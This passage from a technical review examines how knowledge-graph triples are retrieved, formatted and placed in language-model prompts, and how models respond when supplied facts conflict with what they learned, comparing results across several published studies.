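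Their system, Foresight-over-Graph, looks ahead before it prunes. The program first explores up to three hops with a low threshold. It then passes information back from the farthest entities towards the starting point. For a triple t that joins a far entity s to a nearer entity o, the message is

mₜ = hₛ + MLP([hₛ ; zₜ]),

where hₛ is a vector describing what the program has found around s, zₜ encodes the triple together with the question, and MLP is a small neural network. The nearer entity then adds a weighted sum of its incoming messages to its own vector:

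hₒ ← hₒ + φ( Σ αₜ mₜ ).

The weights αₜ are larger for more relevant messages, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The program then scores every triple again. The song next to award B now has an advantage over the other songs.

The language model receives only the high-scoring triples. It selects which to keep in a running memory, gives a tentative answer, and writes new sub-questions if it needs another round. This averages 2.3 calls on WebQSP and 2.8 on CWQ. Hong and colleagues report 15.9 and 22.6 for Think-on-Graph. Since 22.6 exceeds the maximum of 22, they must have used different settings or counted differently, but the gap between the two systems is large either way.

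Without the backward messages, the share of questions whose first answer was correct fell from 80.2% to 68.4% on CWQ and by less than three points on WebQSP. This fits the explanation, because CWQ has longer chains. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35% of WebQSP questions take two hops and none take more, while 59% of CWQ questions take at least two, including 21% that take three or more.

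Hong and colleagues report a relative improvement of 16.58% on CWQ. Their system gave a correct answer somewhere in its output for 87.4% of questions, about 12 percentage points more than the 75.0% for the best earlier system. It can still lose the right branch permanently, because a triple that the language model explicitly rejects can't return in a later round, though one with a low score can.

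### Planning the path first

Luo and colleagues avoid choosing between entities during the search. Their method, Reasoning on Graphs, first has the model write a relation path, a list of relations with no entities in it. One of their questions asks for the home stadium of the baseball team that won the 1946 World Series. A suitable path goes from a championship to the team that won it, and from the team to its stadium.

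1. The model reads the question and generates the three most probable relation paths.
2. The program starts at the 1946 World Series and follows each path through the graph, taking every triple whose relation matches the next step.
3. The model reads all the completed paths and answers.

In probabilities, with a for the answer, q for the question, G for the graph and z for a relation path,

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, z, G) P(z | q),

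where the sum runs over the possible paths. Step 1 supplies the second factor and step 3 the first. The model therefore runs twice, however long the chain is.

An off-the-shelf model would do poorly at step 1 because it hasn't learned the graph's names for relations. Luo and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat-7B on questions with known answers. For each question, they found the shortest paths in the graph from the question's entity to the answer and adjusted the model to make those paths more probable. Training took 38 hours on two A100 GPUs, and adapting the model to a graph about films took another two. One risk is that a shortest path can reach the right answer by accident.

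Plans like these suit facts that change, because the relations in a graph are more stable than the entities they connect. If the team moves to a new stadium and an editor updates the graph, the same path leads to the new stadium, and the planner needs no retraining.

The system's performance depends heavily on the quality of the plan. On WebQSP the full system had an F1 score of 70.8, compared with 49.7 when the model got no paths and 35.2 when it got random ones. On CWQ the full system scored 56.2, compared with 33.8 for no paths and 37.6 for random ones, so random paths were slightly better than none. If all three plans are wrong, the search returns irrelevant facts or nothing. Generating more plans finds more answers but also adds noise, and Luo and colleagues saw little benefit beyond three.

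Even a correct plan can produce several answers. The World Series path ends at both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, which the team uses for spring training. The model correctly picked Busch Stadium, but the two paths consist of the same relations, so it presumably chose using its parametric knowledge. Without the graph, ChatGPT answered Sportsman's Park, where the team played in 1946. Luo and colleagues call this a hallucination, though it looks more like a reasonable answer to another reading of the question.

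The same thing happens with facts that have changed. The plan "member of sports team, then country" is right for Ronaldo, but in a graph without dates it leads to Spain, Italy, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia.

### Searching and backtracking in one run

Think-on-Graph splits its reasoning across many separate calls, and each call has only what the program passes on from earlier ones. In *KG-Reasoner*, Wang and Yu (2026) put the whole search into a single run. They train a reasoning model, which writes out a long line of thought before it answers, to consult the graph along the way.

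To look up a fact, the model writes an entity's name between two search markers. The program retrieves the triples around that entity, ranks them with a small neural network that also takes their neighbours into account, and inserts the best ones into the text. The model then continues writing. If a path looks like a dead end, the model can repeat the search with backtracking switched on. The program then returns to the previous entity and looks for an alternative, going back further if there isn't one.

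In Wang and Yu's example, the question is which sea lies next to a country that uses the euro and borders Hungary. A search might first try Austria, which meets both conditions but has no coast. The model could then go back and try Slovenia, which is on the Adriatic.

Training starts with 500 worked examples that show the model how to search. To teach it to notice errors, Wang and Yu also take correct chains of reasoning, insert mistakes and then correct them. Next comes reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions, in which the model makes 16 attempts at each question and training favours the attempts with the highest reward. The reward is

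R = min(0.5n, 0.8) + 0.5f + a,

where n is the number of searches, f is 1 if the output has the right format, and a is 1 if the answer is correct (both are otherwise 0). A correct answer with no search earns 1.5, and a wrong one after two searches earns 1.3, so the reward pushes the model strongly towards looking things up. Searches after the second earn nothing in themselves and pay off only if they lead to the right answer.

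Wang and Yu tested the design by comparing three set-ups with the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Besides WebQSP and CWQ, they used WebQuestion, whose questions mostly take one hop, and GrailQA, which tests how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of question. The scores are the percentage of questions whose first answer was correct.

| Set-up | CWQ | WebQSP | WebQuestion | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
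| Pipeline based on Think-on-Graph | 67.68 | 82.08 | 74.21 | 61.78 |
| Single run, no backtracking | 75.25 | 91.86 | 84.76 | 73.63 |
| Single run with backtracking | 78.14 | 93.15 | 86.02 | 76.86 |

The full system beats the pipeline by 10 to 15 points. Backtracking accounts for only 1.3 to 3.2 of those points, and it helps most on CWQ and GrailQA, the two datasets with more multi-hop questions.

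Wang and Yu attribute the rest to continuous reasoning, but the comparison doesn't isolate that. They don't report training the pipeline version, so part of the gain may come from training. It is also unclear whether the search tool had help from GPT-4o. They write that GPT-4o helped select entities only in the main experiments, yet the full system has the same four scores in the main results and in this comparison.

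### What the longer reach costs

The four systems make different trade-offs. The CWQ scores below come from different language models, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Model calls per question | Training | CWQ score (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 14.3 on average, at most 22 | None | 67.6 or 69.5 (GPT-4) |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 2 | Language model, 38 hours on two A100 GPUs | 62.6 (Llama-2 7B) |
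| KG-Reasoner | 1 long run with several searches | Language model, on eight A100 GPUs | 78.1 (Qwen3-30B) |
| Foresight-over-Graph | 2.8 on average | Scorer only, on one RTX 5090 GPU | 80.2 (GPT-4o) |

KAPING needs one call to the language model and no training. Think-on-Graph also needs no training, but it makes many calls. The other three need few calls but require training on questions with known answers, and they start from entities that someone has already identified.

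A further test by Wang and Yu suggests that a more complex method doesn't always add much. On QALD-10, with Wikidata as the graph, Qwen3-30B scored 55.9 closed-book and 71.9 with what they label "KG rag", apparently a plain retrieval of facts. A fixed multi-step pipeline reached 73.1, and the full KG-Reasoner 83.7. Plain retrieval therefore provided most of the gain available without training. The pipeline helped more on T-REx, which asks for the missing part of a fact, scoring 70.5 against 65.4 for plain retrieval.

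A long search can be a poor choice for questions that need only one triple. On SimpleQuestions, Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 got 66.7%, below the 85.8% of an earlier system trained for the task, and the method averaged 8.7 calls per question. A program can't always tell beforehand how many hops a question needs, and even in CWQ, 41% of the questions need only one.

Each additional hop can also introduce an error. Hong and colleagues sorted the failures of existing graph methods by hand and found that the most common was an early wrong choice that misdirected the rest of the search. Even if every choice is right, a chain can fail because one of its links is missing from the graph or out of date.

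These scores provide little evidence about that last problem, because WebQuestion and GrailQA, like WebQSP and CWQ, rely on Freebase, which is no longer updated. The accepted answer to the Libya question is still Abdullah al-Thani, who has since left office. When Sun and colleagues switched Think-on-Graph from Freebase to Wikidata, its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.6% on WebQSP and from 58.8% to 54.9% on CWQ. They point out that the questions were built around Freebase and that a very large graph is harder to search. Accuracy may also have fallen because the old answer key marks some current answers as wrong.

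## Writing the facts into the prompt

After choosing its triples, the program has to write them in a form the model can use. Baek and colleagues show their format with the question "Where did Alex Chilton die?", about the American singer. When they gave GPT-3 only the question, it answered, "Alex Chilton died in a car accident on February 10, 1979." This answer is false and doesn't name a place.

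The KAPING prompt has three parts:

1. The instruction reads, "Below are facts in the form of the triple meaningful to answer the question".
2. The triples follow, one per line. The first is "(Alex Chilton, date of death, time: +2010-03-17)", the next two give the cause and manner of death, and the last is "(Alex Chilton, place of death, New Orleans)".
3. The question comes last, after the label "Question:". The label "Answer:" marks where the model should start writing.

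GPT-3 then correctly answered that Chilton died in New Orleans, Louisiana, and added the date and the cause, a heart attack. None of the four triples mentions Louisiana, so the model must have supplied the state from its parametric knowledge. (When Baek and colleagues altered the triples, the answer changed to match.)

### Triples or sentences

KAPING writes a triple into the prompt almost as it appears in the database. A program could instead write it as a sentence, such as "Alex Chilton died in New Orleans", which looks more like the text that models learn from. Baek and colleagues tested this by using a trained model to turn the triples into sentences. The table shows accuracy on WebQSP with Wikidata.

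| Model (parameters) | No facts | Sentences | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (3B) | 18.4% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| OPT (6.7B) | 33.8% | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| T0 (3B) | 24.6% | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| T0 (11B) | 44.2% | 53.2% | 58.7% |

T5 did better with facts written as sentences, T0 (a version of T5 trained further on written instructions) did better with triples, and OPT did about equally well with both.

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested the format more thoroughly in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*. They used questions with known Wikidata queries to collect exactly the triples that lead to the answer, then added random neighbouring triples. They gave these facts to ChatGPT and two sizes of the open model Vicuna as shuffled triples, triples joined into paths, sentences built by fixed rules, or fluent text written by another model. On the two larger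 question sets, shuffled triples gave the best results and fluent text generally did worse. The format also mattered more than the number of surrounding facts.

The fluent text might have done badly because the model that wrote it made mistakes. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues turned to documents that people had written and annotated with triples. Each model answered questions using either the document or its triples. These are the percentages of exact matches for 800 Wikipedia documents:

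| Model | One hop: text | One hop: triples | Two hops: text | Two hops: triples | Three hops: text | Three hops: triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 34.9 | 50.1 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| ChatGPT | 55.3 | 73.4 | 14.3 | 19.9 | 14.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4 | 59.2 | 75.5 | 19.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 25.3 |

Triples gave better results in every comparison, including those on a second collection of biomedical abstracts. But the test favours triples because Dai and colleagues generated the questions from them. The list of triples contained every fact needed to answer a question and little else, while the documents contained a lot of other material. The result is good evidence that models can read triples without trouble, but weaker evidence that a triple works better than a sentence stating the same fact.

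Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *KG2Code*. They tested rewriting the facts as plain prose, as a summary and as step-by-step reasoning, and also tried writing them as computer code. The table gives F1 scores on WikiWebQuestions (WWQ) and LC-QuAD 2.0, a large set of complex questions. The last two rows are for models that Wu and colleagues trained on the task.

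| Form of the facts | Llama-3.1-8B, WWQ | Llama-3.1-8B, LC-QuAD | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, WWQ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LC-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 68.9 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 50.2 |
| Plain prose | 57.3 | 40.4 | 54.7 | 44.4 |
| Summary | 44.9 | 39.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| Step-by-step rewrite | 54.8 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| Triples, with training | 72.4 | 76.0 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| Code, with training | 78.3 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 78.0 |

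Wu and colleagues describe the gains from rewriting as marginal and say it sometimes did worse than plain triples. Llama's losses from plain prose were large, at 12 and 14 points. Qwen gained seven points from summaries on WWQ but lost six from prose on LC-QuAD. Wu and colleagues suggest that their rewriting model, trained on only 4,000 examples, dropped or distorted facts when the material was unfamiliar.

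### Errors that rewriting introduces

In *OMNIA*, Ieng, Sahri and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of distortion. Their system proposes missing facts for a knowledge graph and has a small language model, Mistral-7B, judge them. In one test, they gave the model 500 proposed triples with the instruction to "transform the following triple into a sentence". The sentence had a different meaning from the triple in 38 cases, about 8%. A more explicit prompt, which told the model to convert each triple as it stood whether or not it was valid, preserved the meaning of all 500.

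Some of the proposed triples were false, and the errors came from the model turning these into plausible sentences. The error rate is probably lower for established facts, but this failure is worrying in a method meant to correct outdated knowledge. A fact that changed after training also conflicts with what the rewriting model learned, so the rewriting step could restore the old value before the fact reaches the answering model.

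Larger models make fewer outright errors but add unsupported information. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the text that two models had each produced from 110 small graphs. T5-large, which they had trained for the task, garbled or contradicted a fact in 10 outputs and left out a triple in 11. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a much larger model given a prompt and three examples, left out a triple only once and contradicted nothing, but it added unsupported information in 9 outputs.

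Even small additions of this kind can matter. Priyanka and colleagues give an example from their full data, where "plays for" replaces the graph's relation "club". For Ronaldo and Juventus, that wording would turn a true record of his career into a false statement about the present. Automatic checking is unlikely to catch most such cases, since the two language models they used as judges flagged only one of the 12 unsupported additions in the hand-checked sample. A program that copies each triple unchanged avoids the problem, and its output costs nothing to produce.

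### Facts as code

*KG2Code* turns each triple into a line of Python, such as `graph.add_edge("Two Mafiosi Against Goldfinger", "Dino Verde", relation="screenwriter")`. To answer how many of this film's screenwriters died in Rome, the model writes a short program that finds the screenwriters, keeps those who died in Rome and counts them. Running the program gives the answer. If the program fails to run, the system takes the answer from the comments the model wrote alongside the code.

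Writing the facts as code suits questions that involve counting, comparing or sorting, because the computer does that part exactly. But most of the improvement on LC-QuAD came from training on more than 200,000 examples, which raised Llama's score from 54.2 to 76.0 with ordinary triples. Code added about three more points. On WWQ, code added 5.9 points and the training added 3.5.

GPT-5-Mini needed no training. With code and three worked examples, it scored 75.1 on WWQ and 73.6 on LC-QuAD, compared with 67.9 and 66.9 for plain triples. The plain-triple prompt had no worked examples, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Code also makes the prompt longer. Llama's average input on WWQ was 733 tokens with code and 470 with triples, although its outputs were shorter with code.

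### How many triples, and in what order

Baek and colleagues settled on 10 triples after trying between 1 and 30. Most of their models did best with 5 or 10. A longer list is more likely to contain the answer, but the OPT models got much worse with 15 or 30 because the harm from irrelevant triples outweighed that benefit.

Later studies disagree about how much a long list of facts hurts. Dai and colleagues found little loss from adding neighbouring facts, but their prompts always included the triples that lead to the answer. When Ieng and colleagues used retrieved triples to help Mistral-7B judge proposed facts, two to four triples worked best, and scores fell substantially with more than five. The best number of triples seems to depend on the model and the retriever's quality, so anyone building such a system has to test it.

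More triples also take longer to process. The table shows each model's answer time as a multiple of its time without any facts.

| Triples in the prompt | T0 (3B) | T0 (11B) | OPT (2.7B) | OPT (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.18 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 3.83 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| 30 | 2.49 | 7.76 | 3.77 | 4.06 |

The smaller T0 model got faster with up to five triples because its answers became shorter. Baek and colleagues report that T0 wrote an average of 32 tokens without facts and 15 with ten triples. The larger T0 model slowed down anyway. Whole documents added considerably more time than triples. The smaller OPT model took 3.42 times as long with five web documents, compared with 1.48 times as long with five triples.

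KAPING puts the most relevant triple last, next to the question, which is why Chilton's place of death came at the end of the list. Baek and colleagues chose this order because earlier research had found that models tend to repeat answers from the end of the prompt. When they moved the best triples to the top or shuffled the list, most models did about as well as before, but OPT on WebQSP tended to give the name that came first. KAPING's usual order was therefore probably a poor one for OPT. It would also handle Ronaldo's clubs badly, since the answer could depend on which of two nearly tied triples happened to come first.

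Dai and colleagues also told the models how relevant each triple was. They trained a scorer and used it to sort the triples, group them by relevance, or print a score after each one. The scorer was about 99% accurate on its own test data, but the effect on the models' answers was mixed. Sorting raised Vicuna 13B's score on the KQAPro question set from 32.8 to 37.6 but lowered ChatGPT's from 54.0 to 52.3. On LC-QuAD, printing the relevance scores helped ChatGPT slightly, from 50.6 to 52.5, but lowered Vicuna 7B's result from 32.8 to 26.1.

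### The wording around the facts

Small changes in wording had surprisingly large effects on some of the older models. Baek and colleagues compared the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" with the request "Please answer the following question:". This is the accuracy on WebQSP with Wikidata:

| Model (parameters) | No facts, labels | No facts, "Please" | Facts, labels | Facts, "Please" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
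| T5 (11B) | 15.2% | 5.1% | 35.5% | 20.1% |
| OPT (6.7B) | 33.8% | 22.7% | 53.3% | 48.2% |
| T0 (11B) | 38.9% | 44.2% | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 (6.7B) | 48.5% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 59.7% |

When the prompt included facts, the better wording raised T5's score by 15 points, three quarters of the gain from adding the facts. Wording made much less difference for T0 and GPT-3. In their main results, Baek and colleagues report the better wording for each model, so using one wording for every model would have given somewhat lower scores.

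The instruction above the triples also affects how closely the model follows them. It usually describes the facts as "meaningful to answer the question", which isn't true when retrieval has failed. Baek and colleagues changed this to "might be meaningful". With this wording, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model rose from 42.8% to 51.4% on questions where retrieval had failed, and fell only from 74.2% to 72.9% where it had succeeded.

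The cautious version gains 8.6 points when retrieval fails and loses 1.3 when it succeeds, so it does better overall unless retrieval succeeds more than about 87% of the time. KAPING's ten triples contained an answer for only 60 to 64% of WebQSP questions, so the cautious instruction looks like the better default, at least for this model. However, it encourages the model to rely more on its parametric knowledge, which the triples are meant to correct.

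Worked examples often help language models, but they lowered scores here. With three examples in the prompt, T5 3B fell from 40.4% to 10.2% and T0 11B from 58.7% to 43.5%, while OPT 6.7B lost only three points. Each example came with its own triples, and Baek and colleagues suggest that the models confused those facts with the ones for the actual question. Newer models may handle examples better, since GPT-5-Mini got good results with three examples of code.

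### What a bare triple leaves out

Besides dates and other qualifiers, a bare triple leaves out where the fact came from. For Chilton's place of death this hardly matters, because the answer can't change. For Ronaldo's current club the missing dates matter a great deal. If the prompt lists Juventus and Al-Nassr without them, a model whose training data end in 2020 will tend to favour Juventus. Copying Wikidata's dates into the prompt settles the question:

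- (Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Juventus FC, start: 2018, end: 2021)
- (Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Al-Nassr, start: 2023)

A program could instead remove every fact that has an end date, which shortens the prompt but leaves out the answers to questions about the past. The prompt should also include today's date, because an editor may enter an end date in advance, such as the end of a fixed term of office, and the model can't otherwise determine whether that date has passed.

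When a program has built the graph from text, it can go back to the text for the missing context. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG*, do this for each triple (h, r, t) that they retrieve. The program looks up the documents that mention h or t and splits them into sentences. It then writes the triple out as a short string and picks the sentence s\* whose embedding is most similar to it:

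s\* = argmaxₛ sim("h r t", s).

The prompt then contains (h, r, t, s\*) instead of the bare triple. With GPT-4o mini, this raised exact-match scores from 40.0% to 48.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 42.0% to 49.4% on HotpotQA, two sets of questions that require several facts. Some of the gain may come from sentences that contain an answer missing from the triples, and that part would be due to ordinary text retrieval.

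Huang and colleagues didn't test dated facts separately. Source sentences can help with these facts but can also mislead. "He joined Juventus in 2018" restores the start date but not the end date, and a sentence from a 2019 article saying that Ronaldo plays for Juventus would make the old fact look current. Structured dates are safer where the graph has them.

### Facts as vectors instead of text

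A program can also skip the text and give the model facts as learned vectors. Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano (2026), in *KoRe*, compress all the selected triples around an entity into 20 special tokens:

1. An embedding model turns the names of the entities and relations into vectors.
2. A small neural network combines these into a single vector for the central entity.
3. The program approximates that vector with 20 codes, each from a list of 128.
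4. Another small network converts the codes into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words, and the program inserts them into the prompt.

Cavicchini and colleagues trained these networks along with a small set of added weights in the language model, Qwen3-8B. They then tested the model on completing sentences about entities absent from the training data. Its top prediction was right 3.8% of the time without facts, 28.1% with the compressed facts and 33.9% with the same facts written out as text. The prompts averaged 36, 70 and 252 tokens respectively, so the compressed facts took up about 35 tokens and the written ones about 216.

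Twenty codes from a list of 128 can carry at most 20 × log₂ 128 = 140 bits, about as much as 17 characters of ordinary text. The graphs in this test had up to 100 triples, so most of the detail can't survive the compression, and the model presumably reconstructs many of the names from its parametric knowledge. That would be a serious limitation for a newly appointed minister or a newly founded company. People also can't read the codes to check what the model received, whereas they can see a wrong triple in the prompt.

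KoRe can at least encode an updated graph without new training. Another approach stores new facts in adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the model. Adapters take up no space in the prompt, but Cavicchini and colleagues point out that each new piece of information requires another round of training.

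## When a supplied fact contradicts what the model learned

Putting a current fact in the prompt corrects an outdated answer only if the model uses that fact instead of the one it learned. Baek and colleagues tested this by replacing the true triples in the prompt about Alex Chilton's death with false ones, which gave the date as 1 September 2000, the cause as pancreatic cancer and the place as Los Angeles. GPT-3 repeated all three in its answer. Baek and colleagues took this as a sign that models can adapt to changed facts without retraining.

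A single prompt is very little evidence, and this one was an easy case. GPT-3's closed-book answer was also false, so the false triples had no correct memory to override. Models often learn outdated answers much more firmly, because their training data repeat them many times.

### Stubborn models and compliant ones

Earlier studies of how models respond when the prompt contradicts what they learned seem to disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of them. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), models followed the supplied text about 96% of the time.

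Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answers are names, dates or numbers and replaced every mention of the answer in the accompanying passage. In a passage about whom the United States fought in the First World War, "Germany" became "Taiwan", and the model still answered Germany. They measured this behaviour with the memorisation ratio,

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ),

where pₒ is the share of answers that give the original name and pₛ the share that give the substitute. The ratio leaves out answers that give neither, and there were many of those.

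The 47% is a poor summary of their results. Their main model was a T5 model they had trained to answer questions from passages. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The ratio also rose with model size, reaching 50% or more for the largest T5 on familiar material.

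Xie and colleagues first asked each model a question with no passage in the prompt. They then had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch supporting a different answer. If a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the passage would argue that it was Jeff Dean. When the prompt contained two such passages and none supporting the model's original answer, ChatGPT kept that answer 3.7% of the time, which is probably where the 96% comes from. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%.

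Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between the two studies to the coherence of the evidence. Swapping a name leaves clues to the old answer in the rest of the text. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, London has replaced Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. A passage written from scratch has no such clues. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Xie and colleagues, who gave the same models both kinds of text. The models kept their own answers much more often when the text had a swapped name.

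Coherence is probably not the only factor. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to T5's training, its ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, so training matters a great deal too. The passages in the later study were also persuasive. One cited an official government website as proof that the capital of France is Néma, a town in Mauritania.

A triple has no surrounding text that could reveal the old answer, but it also has no argument or source to support the new one. The two studies therefore don't establish how models treat triples.

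They do suggest that correction is less reliable when the prompt supports both answers. Given one passage for each, GPT-4 kept its own answer more than 60% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer in 33% of cases when the passage supporting that answer came first and in 83% when it came last. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that the model kept only 2 to 15% of its memorised answers when every passage had a substitute name, but leaned towards the original answer when only some did. An undated list of Ronaldo's clubs creates the same situation, because it includes both the old answer and the new one.

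Irrelevant text can also displace an answer the model would otherwise have given. When Xie and colleagues supplied one unrelated passage, ChatGPT repeated its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. KAPING supplies ten triples whether or not any are relevant, so a failed search could prevent a correct answer.

### One false sentence, five models

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment used evidence that closely resembles a triple. It used 450 questions from PopQA, a question set built from Wikidata triples, divided into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, the study took a wrong answer of the right type from Wikidata and put it into one flat statement. One statement named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, although he died decades before the television series began. As a KAPING triple, this would read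 "(Breaking Bad, director, John Farrow)".

Each model answered under several conditions, of which three matter most here:

1. The model got only the question, which revealed its trained answer.
2. In a new conversation, it got the false sentence followed by the question.
3. In another conversation, its trained answer already stood as its first reply. The next message announced that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

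The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last two columns split the results for the third condition by how well known the subject is.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Least-viewed third | Most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
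| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

KAPING puts its facts before the question in a fresh prompt, so it corresponds to the first column of results, where four of the five models nearly always adopted a false statement given without a source. This should help correct outdated answers, but it also means that an error in the graph will usually reach the reader.

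A model follows a supplied fact less often once it has already answered the question. This could arise when an assistant looks up a fact only after the user objects to its answer, or when an agent drafts a reply before calling a lookup tool. A program can avoid the problem by retrieving the facts before the model answers. Reminding the model of its answer, with "You said" and the answer in the same message as the false sentence, had much less effect on Claude and GPT-5.5, which still followed the sentence 94.2% and 98.2% of the time.

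To measure the effect of popularity, the study fitted a logistic regression to the third condition:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β log(v + 1),

where p is the probability that the model adopts the false answer and v is the number of monthly page views. The estimates of β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. Claude's was −0.39, so a subject with ten times as many views has odds about 10^(−0.39), or 0.41, times as high. Gemini's effect was less certain and disappeared in some of the checks.

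DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates its resistance, because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer. The paper's discussion section gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results section gives that figure for obscure ones. The models' closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong.

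When the prompt reminded Llama of its earlier answer, Llama adopted the supplied false answer in 83.0% of the cases where it had been wrong and 56.6% of those where it had been right. An outdated answer is wrong today, but the model learned it in the same way as a correct one, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often Llama would accept a correction to outdated knowledge. Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer at almost the same rate whether they had been right or wrong.

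### Telling the model which source to use

Instructions had a larger effect than anything else in Jeripity Venkata's study. On 100 of the questions, all five models adopted the false answer every time when the prompt told them to answer only from the document. When a second prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude and 11.8% for Gemini, but only to 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

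Jeripity Venkata suggests that instructing a model to check unverified claims against its own knowledge might protect it from false documents. This would be counterproductive when the model's knowledge is outdated. A model that checks a new president's name against its training data will find the previous president's and may reject the correction. It would probably be better to tell the model that the facts are more recent than its training and to give their date.

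Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got less clear-cut results with longer passages. They chose questions with at least two defensible answers, found which one each model consistently gave, and then showed the model a passage that agreed with its answer, one that plausibly contradicted it, or one that implausibly contradicted it. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and an implausible one was a dance party.

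When instructed to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its own answer 89.2% of the time if the supplied passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.5 resisted Jeripity Venkata's false sentences far better under a similar instruction. The two tests used different models, but they also used different evidence, and a random name in a single sentence is easier to dismiss than a real passage defending a reasonable view.

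The opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage, didn't work perfectly either. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. A correct update can seem implausible given a model's old training data, for example if an outsider has since won an election.

Sun, Bai and Dredze also found that repeating a contradictory passage helped models follow it about as much as, or more than, adding an explanation did. A program could easily repeat a triple too, though their experiment used only passages.

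The same conflict can distort the scores in studies like these, because researchers often have a language model mark the answers and its own knowledge is outdated too. In a small check of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human markers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement), while the humans agreed with each other at 0.90. GPT-4o rejected one answer that matched the passage because the passage gave dangerous medical advice. A model could similarly mark a new office-holder's name as an error.

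### Facts that change over time

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that facts that change over time were harder to override than facts that never change. If this is true in general, supplying facts in the prompt works least well for the knowledge most likely to be outdated.

The study paired each question with a Wikipedia passage and with a copy of that passage in which a similar name replaced the answer. It called a model persuaded if adding the passage changed the model's answer to match the passage, and stubborn if the model gave the same answer with and without the passage and that answer didn't match the passage. The three models tested each had about 7 billion parameters.

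| Model | Persuaded, static facts | Persuaded, changing facts | Stubborn, static facts | Stubborn, changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |

The share of persuaded cases was 17 to 19 points lower for changing facts, while the share of stubborn ones rose by about three points at most. In most of the additional failures, therefore, the models must have given neither the old answer nor the one in the passage.

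Marjanović and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicts within the model's own knowledge. The training data contain several answers to a question about a changing fact, so a new answer has to compete with all of them. The number of Wikidata edits to a fact was the best predictor of how far a passage shifted the model's answers. More edits went with smaller shifts, with a correlation of −0.27, while the subject's popularity had a correlation of only 0.10. All the predictors together explained just 14% of the variation in these shifts.

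The weak point is their definition of a changing fact, which covers any fact with more than one edit, even though people also edit entries to fix a mistake or add a synonym. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 "temporal" facts had an edit count of just two. Some of the questions ask who directed a film, which can't change once the film is out. The result is therefore at least partly about edited facts that never changed.

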